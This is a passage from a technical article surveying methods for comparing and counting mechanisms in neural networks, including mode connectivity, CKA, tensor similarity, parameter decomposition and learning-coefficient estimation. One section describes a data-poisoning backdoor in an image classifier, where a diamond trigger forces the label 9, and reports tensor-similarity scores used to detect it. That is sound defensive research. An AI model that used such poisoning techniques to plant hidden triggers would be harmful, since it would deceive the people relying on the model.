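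Tran and colleagues obtained less favourable results with a method that uses only the weights. When they reinitialised and retrained just the first attention layer of small transformers, matching the order of the heads left 62–91% of the original loss barrier. Changing the bases as well left 7–12% of it. But when they retrained whole models, barriers were low only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three large text collections.

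The two sets of results are compatible, because Li and Shen trained their alignment on the loss itself. The results also show why failing to find a low barrier doesn't prove that none exists. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

### What a barrier shows about mechanisms

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's mechanisms by the kinds of change to the input, such as a new background, that leave its loss unaffected. Two networks are mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change leave both their losses unaffected. The paper conjectures that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no line with a low barrier connects them, even after allowing for symmetries.

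To test this, they added a small box to photographs, whose position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on ordinary photographs did not use it. No straight line with a low barrier connected the two kinds of network, even after reordering neurons, but curved paths did. Because curved paths can connect networks with different mechanisms, a low-loss path with a bend is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a straight one. This applies to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), which finds that a barrier remains between aligned transformers and that bending the path once largely removes it.

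The same experiments showed that retraining can leave a mechanism in place. Lubana and colleagues took a network trained with boxes on 60% of its images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. When they replaced the photograph but kept the box, the network still gave the class indicated by the box 83% of the time. A training method that deliberately created a barrier to the original network and encouraged similar features for images with and without boxes reduced that rate to 9%.

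The conjecture has exceptions if the only symmetries allowed are reordering and rescaling neurons. The networks f and g from the section on hidden symmetries compute the same function, so the same changes to the input leave their outputs unchanged. If we pair the neurons that fold along the same line, their incoming weights cancel halfway between the networks, and the midpoint outputs −8 everywhere. Rescaling can restore f's three folds at the midpoint, but the output is then 2 too low because the output biases, −6 and −10, still average to −8. Any other pairing puts folds in the wrong places.

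The converse, that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism, is more clearly false, though Lubana and colleagues don't claim it. The network from the previous section that mixes two routes to x₁²x₂² is a counterexample. Its output is t(x₁x₂)² + (1 − t)(x₁²)(x₂²), which equals x₁²x₂² for every t. Raising t from 0 to 1 with all other parameters fixed therefore moves the parameters in a straight line from one route to the other without changing the output, so the barrier is exactly zero on any data.

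A low barrier therefore means that the mixed networks perform well on the test data. With learned matching, it also means that a search through many possible alignments succeeded. Applying learned matching to networks that rely on different cues would be a useful check, since Lubana and colleagues only reordered neurons.

### Comparing activity on data

Comparing activity avoids the search for an alignment. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' activity on the same inputs. For each network, it tabulates the dot products between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs. It then centres the two tables and computes their cosine similarity. Reordering or rotating the neurons doesn't change the dot products, so the networks don't need matching neurons or even the same width.

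Rescaling individual neurons can change the cosine similarities between a layer's activity on different inputs. Suppose a layer has the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). Its activity on the input (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its activity on (1, 0) and on (0, 1). If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, these similarities become 0.995 and 0.10, although the network still computes the same function.

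Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that symmetries of networks with one hidden layer can change activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by undoing such changes. In wide networks, these changes are enough to make similar activity an unreliable sign of similar function. Starting from two-neuron networks that compute XOR, Theiss and colleagues constructed wider networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated tables of dot products. They also constructed networks that computed different functions but had highly correlated tables.

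They prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function removes this ambiguity. In the example above, the original version has the smallest weights, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal. One could therefore put both networks into this form before comparing their activity.

The right similarity measure also depends on the layer. At full rank, two networks with equal output scores have final hidden vectors that match up to an invertible linear map. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal output scores imply nearly matching vectors. CKA is unchanged by rotations but not by all invertible linear maps, so it can be low for two final layers that contain the same information.

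A linear fit between the layers doesn't have this problem, but if there are no more examples than hidden dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any target perfectly. The fit therefore has to be tested on held-out examples.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the interaction tensors of bilinear networks. If T and S are the interaction tensors of two layers, their tensor similarity is

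⟨T, S⟩ / (‖T‖ ‖S‖)

The inner product ⟨T, S⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖T‖ is the square root of ⟨T, T⟩. The score is 1 exactly when one tensor, and therefore one function, is a positive multiple of the other. Comparing only the entries for one output gives a score for that output.

We can compute the inner product without building the tensors. A neuron with outgoing vector d and incoming vectors l and r, and another with d′, l′ and r′, together contribute

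½ (d·d′) [(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)]

and we add up these contributions over all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. The two terms in brackets come from symmetrising the inputs.

For the two forms of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, two of the four neuron pairs contribute ½ each and the others contribute 0, so the inner product between the layers is 1. The inner product of the first layer with itself is also ½ + ½ = 1. In the second layer, each neuron paired with itself contributes 1, and the two neurons paired with each other contribute −½ in each order, for a total of 1. The similarity is therefore 1/√(1 · 1) = 1.

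For deeper networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a recursion that carries one matrix G from layer to layer:

1. Start with the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same inputs.
2. At each layer, compute the inner products of all pairs of neurons as above, but replace each dot product such as l·l′ with lᵀGl′. Here G describes how the incoming values of one network overlap with those of the other.
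3. Combine these numbers using the outgoing weights. Each entry of the new G is the inner product between one output of this layer in the first network and one output in the second.
4. After the last layer, add up the diagonal entries of G. Repeat the calculation for each network with itself to get the two norms.

In matrix form, with L, R and D for the layer's weights in the first network and L′, R′ and D′ for those in the second, steps 2 and 3 are

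new G = ½ D [(LGL′ᵀ) * (RGR′ᵀ) + (LGR′ᵀ) * (RGL′ᵀ)] D′ᵀ

where * multiplies matrices entry by entry. The saving is large. Two bilinear layers in a row compute polynomials of degree 4, and with 512 inputs the full array has about 69 billion entries for each output. The recursion only multiplies matrices of the size of the layers. A change of basis between layers has no effect on the result, because G changes to compensate.

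### The Gaussian version

The main version of the score uses a different inner product, the average product of the two networks' outputs on standard Gaussian inputs. For a quadratic output with interaction matrix A in one network and B in the other, this average is

2⟨A, B⟩ + tr A · tr B

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula comes from the average of a product of four Gaussian inputs, which is a sum over the three ways to split them into pairs. One way pairs A's two inputs with each other and B's with each other, which gives the product of the traces. The other two ways pair A's inputs with B's, and each gives ⟨A, B⟩. For several outputs, we add up the results. The formula assumes that there are no biases, since the constant input that represents them is always 1 and not Gaussian.

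Both versions give a score of 1 for the same pairs of functions, but they can differ greatly below 1. The functions x₁² and x₂² have a plain similarity of 0 but a Gaussian similarity of 1/3, because both are never negative. The gap grows with the number of inputs. The sum of the first 50 squared inputs and the sum of the next 50 have no term in common, so their plain similarity is 0. Their Gaussian similarity is 2,500/2,600, or about 0.96, because both sums stay close to 50 on random inputs.

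Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian score predicts the similarity of outputs on other kinds of input. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. Across pairs of checkpoints, the correlation between the two similarities exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions but was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. Because the networks never had to choose that number, many of their weights hardly affected the result but still influenced the tensor score.

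### Experiments with tensor similarity

The image classifier from the first section learned to label any house number with a small black diamond as a 9. The attack changed 10% of the training images. It succeeded on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the attack. The table shows the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average between checkpoints from different periods, so a larger number means the score separates the periods more clearly.

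| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Interaction tensors, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Interaction tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but this test requires knowing the trigger in advance. The tensor score needs no images, and the separate scores for each output point to the class that the attack targeted. However, it requires a trusted earlier checkpoint and doesn't show what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence for detecting changes is more thorough than their evidence for tracing them to particular components.

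A second experiment tested whether the score responds to a known change in a single output. The researchers trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then added the others one at a time. After adding the 9, they kept training on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9 from the training data, and finally put it back. The tensor score for the output 9 separated the checkpoints into two groups, depending on whether the most recent training data included that digit. The similarity between the groups was close to zero. CKA on the outputs and the cosine similarity of the weights gave much weaker signals.

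They then repeated the test across training runs. They took a second network, with different starting weights and training data, and subtracted its interaction tensor before it learned the 9 from its tensor afterward. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot the 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit. Separately trained networks all take pixels as inputs, so their tensors can be compared directly.

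The third experiment followed a single bilinear layer as it learned addition modulo 113. Its validation accuracy jumped from chance to perfect long after the layer had memorised the training examples. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, for the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy, and that its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

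A drawback of using the score to compare finished networks on this task is that two networks can both use the angle-adding formula and still have a similarity of 0. This happens when each uses a single, different frequency, such as 1 and 17, because the products of their entries add up to zero.

The last experiment used a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million weights. Each head multiplied two sets of attention scores instead of using softmax, which makes an attention layer a polynomial of degree 5. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from training on about 4 billion tokens. The tensor score divided training into several periods with sharp transitions between them. The other measures, which included comparisons of outputs on text and on Gaussian inputs, separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short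 word sequences also kept changing through most of training, but in this experiment nobody knew in advance which changes the score should detect.

### What the score misses in deep networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a score that doesn't depend on whether a mechanism is concentrated in one layer or distributed over several, but their recursion doesn't achieve this for networks with more than one layer. The two networks for x₁²x₂² show the problem. They may count as different mechanisms because they group the factors differently.

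The product-first network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer, and the interaction matrix of this product has ½ in its two off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The squares-first network computes x₁² and x₂², whose matrices each have a single 1 on the diagonal. No entry is nonzero in both networks, so every entry of G is zero after the first layer. The second layer's inner products all contain G, so they are also zero, and the similarity is 0. On Gaussian inputs, the two networks' outputs are identical, so the similarity of their outputs is 1.

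The recursion fails because it symmetrises each layer separately. It can exchange the two inputs of a product, or the two products that enter the second layer, but it can't exchange inputs that belong to different products, which it would have to do to turn (x₁x₂)(x₁x₂) into (x₁x₁)(x₂x₂). It averages over only 8 of the 24 ways to reorder four inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain in their appendix that they restrict the symmetrisation because averaging over every order would require building the full array.

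A layer-by-layer score of 1 still guarantees that the arrays are proportional, and therefore that the functions are too. But the functions may be equal even when the score is below 1.

An easier way to test whether two deep bilinear networks compute the same function is to run both on one random input. These networks compute polynomials, and two different polynomials agree only on a set of lower dimension, so different functions will almost certainly give different outputs, apart from rounding errors.

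The layer-by-layer score is more interesting as a measure of mechanisms. It gives 0 for the squares-first and product-first networks, but 1 for the squares-first network and the version with (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 as intermediate results, which differs from it only by a change of basis. For the network that mixes the two routes, its similarity to the squares-first network is

(1 − t) / √((1 − t)² + t²/2)

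The score falls smoothly from 1 at t = 0 to 0.82 at t = 0.5, 0.16 at t = 0.9 and 0 at t = 1. It therefore measures how much of the computation takes each route, with no sharp boundary between mechanisms.

In the language-model experiment, some of the transitions that only the tensor score detected could therefore be changes in how computation was divided between the two layers, with little effect on the model's function.

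### Ordinary architectures

The table matches each question to a measure and shows where that measure is available.

| Question | Measure | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights the same up to known symmetries? | Distance after matching | Most architectures, but the search may fail |
| How similar are the functions over all inputs? | Tensor similarity | A single bilinear layer |
| Do the layers divide the computation in the same way? | Layer-by-layer tensor similarity | Deep bilinear networks |
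| Does a layer contain the same information? | Linear fit, tested on new examples | Any architecture |
| Do the networks behave alike on certain data? | Similarity of outputs | Any architecture |

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the second question also has an exact answer. Theiss and colleagues use the identity ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2 to split each network into a sum of absolute values and a linear remainder. They prove that two networks, possibly of different widths, are equivalent under their symmetries exactly when both parts match. These symmetries include the hidden ones that connect f and g. Both parts match for f and g, which have the same three absolute values and the same remainder, since −4/2 − 6 and 4/2 − 10 both equal −8.

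A graded score is possible as well if the neurons have no biases. On standard Gaussian inputs, the average product of ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(v·x) is

‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between w and v. Adding up these averages over all pairs of neurons, multiplied by their outgoing weights, gives the Gaussian similarity directly from the weights. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) have a similarity of 0.93.

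Nothing comparable exists for deeper ReLU networks. Suppose a score equals 1 exactly when two functions are proportional. We could then use it to check whether a network always outputs zero. We would add 1 to the network's output and compare the result with a network that outputs 1 everywhere. A score of 1 would mean that the original network's output is constant, and evaluating it at one input would show whether that constant is zero. This check is coNP-complete, so the score can be computed exactly in polynomial time only if P = NP. We can still estimate the similarity by averaging over random inputs, but if a rule operates only on rare inputs, the sample may contain none of them.

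Another option is to make the network more like a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the gated layers of a pretrained language model with a small increase in loss, and tensor similarity applies to each resulting layer separately. The softmax in the attention heads and the normalisation between layers still prevent the recursion from covering the whole model.

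## Counting mechanisms

Counting mechanisms can mean counting the different solutions training finds, the parts of one network, or the free parameters that network uses. A symmetry can affect one of these counts but not another. For example, reordering n neurons gives each solution up to n! copies but doesn't change the number of free parameters.

### Different solutions

Suppose training a network with one hidden layer of n neurons can end at N different weight settings. If no two neurons in a solution are alike, the solution appears in n! different orders, so there are N/n! solutions up to reordering. With tanh neurons, sign flips raise the number of copies to 2ⁿ · n!, which is about 3.7 billion for ten neurons.

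Dividing the number of ordered outcomes by n! gives the wrong count if some neurons are duplicates. Suppose each of three neurons can end up as either A or B. There are eight ordered outcomes, and 8/3! is about 1.33, but the correct count is four: AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB. AAB and ABB each appear in three orders, while AAA and BBB each appear in only one.

Burnside's lemma, a standard result about groups, handles duplicates correctly. It gives the number of orbits as the average number of outcomes that a member of the group leaves unchanged. Here the identity leaves all eight outcomes unchanged, each of the three swaps leaves four, and each of the two cyclic shifts leaves two. The number of orbits is therefore (8 + 12 + 4)/6 = 4.

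If we also allow rescaling, two ReLU neurons count as duplicates whenever rescaling turns one into the other. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 is a duplicate of one with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, because swapping them and then rescaling both restores the original weights. Ramakrishnan instead requires all of one neuron's weights to be the same positive multiple of the other's. That condition can't be right, because rescaling shrinks the outgoing weights when it enlarges the incoming ones. Neurons with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) satisfy the condition, but they contribute different functions, ReLU(x) and 4 ReLU(x).

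Continuous symmetries give each solution infinitely many copies, so we can't divide by the number of copies. We can still count orbits, for example by counting canonical forms, but there may be infinitely many of those too. Two ReLU neurons with equal incoming weights can split a fixed total outgoing weight in infinitely many ways, nearly all in different orbits. In such cases, it is more useful to give the dimension of the family of solutions that remains after we remove the symmetries, which is one in this example.

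Volume measures how much of the weight space a solution occupies. For two squaring neurons with weight matrix W, rotation moves the weights around a circle of length 2π‖W‖. Rescaling moves them along a curve of infinite length, so we have to measure the curve using a probability distribution over the weights, such as the one they are initialized from. The volume then depends on that distribution as well as on the network.

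Two training runs almost never end in exactly the same orbit, so researchers have to cluster runs using a similarity score and a threshold. The count depends just as much on the choice of symmetry group. Networks that add modulo 59 with three frequencies can use 3,654 sets of frequencies, which form 126 classes if we allow renumbering and a single class if we renumber for each neuron separately.

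### Parts of a quadratic output

A bilinear layer has as many parts as active neurons if the only symmetries we allow are reordering and rescaling. If we instead allow every parameter change that preserves the layer's function, we can count only the parts needed to compute that function, and their number depends on whether we define a part as a product or a square.

Suppose the interaction matrix of a single output has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, so its signature is (p, q). The eigenvector form has one square for each nonzero eigenvalue, so it has p + q parts. The smallest number of bilinear neurons that can compute the same output is max(p, q).

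This many neurons are enough because one neuron can compute a positive and a negative square together, since s² − t² = (s + t)(s − t). Each remaining square needs its own neuron.

Fewer neurons would not be enough. The output is positive for every nonzero input in some p-dimensional space. With fewer than p neurons, some nonzero input in that space would make l·x zero for every neuron, so the output would be zero instead of positive. The same argument applies to the q negative eigenvalues.

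| Output | Signature | Fewest bilinear neurons | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂² | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| x₁² + x₂² | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − x₄² | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |

Any invertible change of the input's basis preserves the signature and therefore both counts. This makes the counts more robust than the eigenvalues, which only rotations and reflections preserve.

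But the number of parts doesn't determine what they are. Every minimal network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has two neurons, but the pair can be any member of a four-dimensional family, not counting rescalings.

The counts are also sensitive to small terms. The output x₁² + x₂² + 0.01x₃² has three parts, though a researcher might want to ignore the last one. Ignoring small eigenvalues makes the count depend on the basis again. If an earlier layer produces the inputs, we can divide x₃ by 10 there and compensate in the bilinear layer. The network still computes the same function, but the third eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 1.

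### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of components, looks for parts without assuming that they are neurons or eigenvectors. Braun and colleagues designed their attribution-based method to minimise the length of a description of the components in use, averaged over the data. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. It estimates each component's importance from the gradient of the output.
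2. It runs the network with only the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.
3. It penalises active components whose matrices have high rank, because these take longer to describe.

Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of compute. Researchers also have to choose k, the number of components used on each input, which is one of the numbers they want to discover.

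Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces u vᵀ, and small auxiliary networks predict each piece's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may disappear completely, partly or not at all. Training minimises three quantities:

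- the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights
- the change in the output caused by the random multipliers
- the total importance of all pieces, with each g raised to some power

The random multipliers prevent the method from using a separate piece for every input. Suppose the weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity. A piece with u = v = (1, 0) gives the correct output for the input (1, 0), and a piece with u = v = (1, 1)/√2 does so for (1, 1). But if both are on, the input (1, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), so the second piece is not safe to ignore on that input.

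The data can determine which pieces the method prefers when the weights alone do not. Suppose every input to the 2×2 identity matrix has only one nonzero entry. Each input then needs one active piece if the pieces lie along the coordinate axes, but two if they lie along rotated axes. If both entries are usually nonzero, inputs usually need two active pieces with either choice of axes.

The 2026 successor, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.), adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging multipliers. It also penalizes pieces that are often active, because one rank-one matrix can contain several circuits. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits combine into eight such matrices, so a method without this penalty could count eight pieces instead of 64.

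The penalty multiplies a piece's importance by log₂(1 + s), where s is its total importance over a batch of data. One piece that is fully active on eight tokens has a total penalty of 8 · log₂ 9 = 25.4. Two pieces, each fully active on four of those tokens, have a total penalty of 2 · 4 · log₂ 5 = 18.6, so minimizing the penalty favors splitting the original piece.

### How many components the methods found

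The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all five toy networks it was tested on, including two that the attribution-based method couldn't handle. Mechanisms are easy to count in such networks. In one that processes 100 input features, parameter decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the first weight matrix, one for each feature.

For the four-layer language model, the adversarial method could use up to 38,912 pieces. It used about a quarter of them, and only about 2% of those were active at a typical token.

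| Layer | Pieces in use | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The total depends on what "in use" means. The table includes every piece with an average importance above one in a million. In another experiment, 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. This number hardly changed when the available space varied from half to four times the original, whereas the number of features in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the space. This is good evidence that the method doesn't simply fill whatever space it has.

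However, the pieces differ between runs. Pieces matched across two runs with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the output directions u and 0.52 for the input directions v, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained separately on each layer showed the opposite pattern. Their features agreed much better across seeds (0.81), but the number of features depended on the dictionary size. Agreement between runs and a stable count are therefore separate tests, and neither kind of method passed both.

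The number of pieces may be more stable than their identity, as with the two neurons for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions.

The low agreement also weakens one of their checks for splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in their smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for one type of transcoder. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and many pieces may have had no match.

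The active pieces don't account for everything the model does. With only those pieces switched on at each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces judged unimportant could also cause large errors in combination. Damaging multipliers found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.83, and those found by a 320-step search changed them by 40.2.

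A piece also isn't necessarily a whole mechanism, because a mechanism may span several matrices, so the 9,972 pieces are not 9,972 mechanisms. The researchers developed a way to cluster pieces that are active together, but they didn't carefully tune the setting that controls the trade-off between having many simple clusters and a few complex ones.

### Counting only what a task uses

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs. A catch-all component for each weight matrix absorbs everything else. When they chose three of the toy network's 100 features, the method found exactly three mechanisms.

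In the four-layer language model, the method found 1,638 pieces used to predict CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. It needed about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition required. A model built from these pieces alone predicted CSS much like the original but failed on English and on other programming languages. Many of the pieces also serve other kinds of text, so adding up the counts for separate tasks doesn't give the total for the model.

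A smaller test shows this overlap directly. The researchers decomposed the model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first together and then separately. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 18 matched pieces from the numpy decomposition only, 19 matched pieces from the pandas decomposition only, 32 matched pieces from both, and eight had no strong match. Repeating the joint decomposition with a different seed produced similar pieces, especially in their input directions.

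A larger model with 12 layers used 248 pieces on the same two prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The model then completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This result is stronger evidence than a count, because the method never trains its pieces to work when rearranged.

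The method may miss backup mechanisms. If two mechanisms do the same job, one may be enough to reproduce the output, and the catch-all component can absorb the other.

### Whether these counts survive a change of basis

Suppose a symmetry multiplies each weight matrix on the left and right by invertible matrices, as reordering, rescaling and changes of basis in attention heads do. Transforming every rank-one piece in the same way gives new rank-one pieces that add up to the new weights, and every choice of multipliers on the pieces gives the same output as before. An exact decomposition of the original network therefore becomes an exact decomposition of the transformed network, with the same number of pieces.

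The training procedures, however, are sensitive to rescaling. The attribution-based method penalises the size of a component's singular values as a stand-in for its rank, and rescaling changes those values. The stochastic method measures how far the sum of the components is from the original weights, so rescaling changes how much each error contributes to that measure. Either method could therefore find different numbers of components in equivalent networks. Decomposing several networks from the same orbit and comparing the counts would test this directly.

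Symmetries that mix weight matrices can change even the exact count. A bilinear layer can compute x₁² − x₂² with one neuron, as (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), or with two squaring neurons. With one neuron, each of the matrices L, R and D has rank one, so three pieces are enough. With two neurons, L and R each have rank two, so an exact decomposition needs at least five pieces. The number of pieces therefore depends on how the layer computes the function.

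### Free parameters in an attention head

Some of the weights in a piece or a neuron may be redundant. In an attention head where the residual stream has width d and the queries and keys have width k, the query and key matrices together contain 2dk weights. Without position encoding, the symmetry group has k² dimensions, so 2dk − k² free parameters remain at full rank. With rotary encoding, the group has only k dimensions.

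For d = 4,096 and k = 128, the numbers are:

| | No position encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Directions of symmetry | 16,384 | 128 |
| Free parameters | 1,032,192 | 1,048,448 |

The symmetries remove 1.6% of the parameters without position encoding and about 0.01% with it, so we can learn little from them about how complex a head is.

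The subtraction also fails when the product of the query and key matrices has a rank lower than k. In the smallest case, d = k = 1, the query weight x and the key weight y are single numbers. If their correct product is zero, the loss behaves like (xy)² near x = y = 0. Rescaling doesn't move the origin, so subtracting the dimension of its orbit leaves two free parameters. But the loss has no curvature there in any direction, which suggests that there are no free parameters.

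### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which extends statistics to models whose parameters are not identifiable, resolves this by measuring volume. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains the local version. We take all weight settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it and observe how their volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. It behaves like

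ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

up to a constant factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity.

If the loss is the sum of the squares of n weights, the region is a ball of radius √ε with volume proportional to ε^(n/2), so λ = n/2. We can therefore read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to this number, and one whose effect is proportional to w⁴ adds half a parameter. In the example with loss (xy)², λ is 1/2 (and m is 2), so there is one effective parameter.

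Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve λ, so it has the same value at every point of an orbit. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) notes that finite symmetry groups don't affect λ, because copying a region a finite number of times only multiplies its volume by a constant.

For attention heads, Varadarajan and colleagues combine the symmetry argument with a known result on products of matrices. They study attention on graphs and assume that every change in the query-key product affects the attention scores in a way softmax can't hide. If the correct product has rank r, and the unused columns of both weight matrices are zero, then

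2λ = r(2d − r) + (d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first term is the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r. The other terms come from 2(d − r)(k − r) weights that affect the product only when multiplied by one another, so they count for about half. For d = 4,096 and k = 128, the formula gives:

| Rank of the product | 2dk − k² | Effective parameters, 2λ |
|---|---|---|
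| 128 | 1,032,192 | 1,032,192 |
| 64 | 1,032,192 | 777,216 |
| 0 | 1,032,192 | 520,192 |

Trained matrices almost never have exactly rank 64, but the volume at a given ε still roughly follows the formula if the singular values beyond the largest 64 are small compared with √ε.

Two heads that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients. Suppose d = k = 2 and the correct product of the query and key matrices is zero. If both matrices are zero, the formula gives three effective parameters. If only the key matrix is zero and the query matrix is invertible, each of the four key weights has an ordinary quadratic effect on the loss, which gives four effective parameters.

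Equal coefficients don't show that two mechanisms are the same, either. Any two full-rank heads of the same size have the same λ under these assumptions, whatever they attend to.

### Testing the estimators

Exact formulas for λ exist only for special cases, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling. A common method starts at the trained weights and takes small steps that combine the gradient with random noise, while a penalty on distance keeps the weights nearby. If t controls how strongly the sampling is weighted toward low loss, the average loss exceeds the minimum by about λ/t, so multiplying this excess by t estimates λ.

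*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) tested such an estimator against exact values. The networks apply the same 2 × 2 matrix at every layer and raise the outputs to a power between layers. The matrix depends on only two parameters, both zero at the test point. The table shows the results for squaring.

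| Layers | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With one layer, the loss grows quadratically in one direction and as a fourth power in another, which gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4. Each further layer makes the loss flatter near zero. At five layers, the two parameters count as only 0.05 effective parameters. The estimates were too low in every test that produced a number, and the estimator became unstable for some of the deepest networks. All the tests used the same sampling settings, so careful tuning might reduce the errors.

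Noise can instead make estimates too high. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) used two toy problems with λ = 1/2 and added random errors to the measured loss, like those from evaluating a network on small batches of data. An estimator that took the lowest measured loss as the minimum estimated λ at about 11. The noise had lowered that loss by only about 0.001, but the estimator multiplied the error by t = 10,000.

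Another estimator uses the variance of the loss, so it doesn't require knowing the minimum. It gave about 6.8 because it also included the variance of the noise. Cai measured the loss several times at each point to find the noise variance and subtracted it, which lowered the estimates to 0.58 and 0.43. These are close to the values that exact calculations give at this t.

Cai then followed five digit classifiers during training. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the networks were becoming simpler from the first estimate, or more complex from the second. The rise in the corrected estimate also depended on the tether, ranging from 5.5 with the tightest to 101 with a looser one. Cai therefore treats these numbers as measurements at a chosen scale, not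 as learning coefficients.
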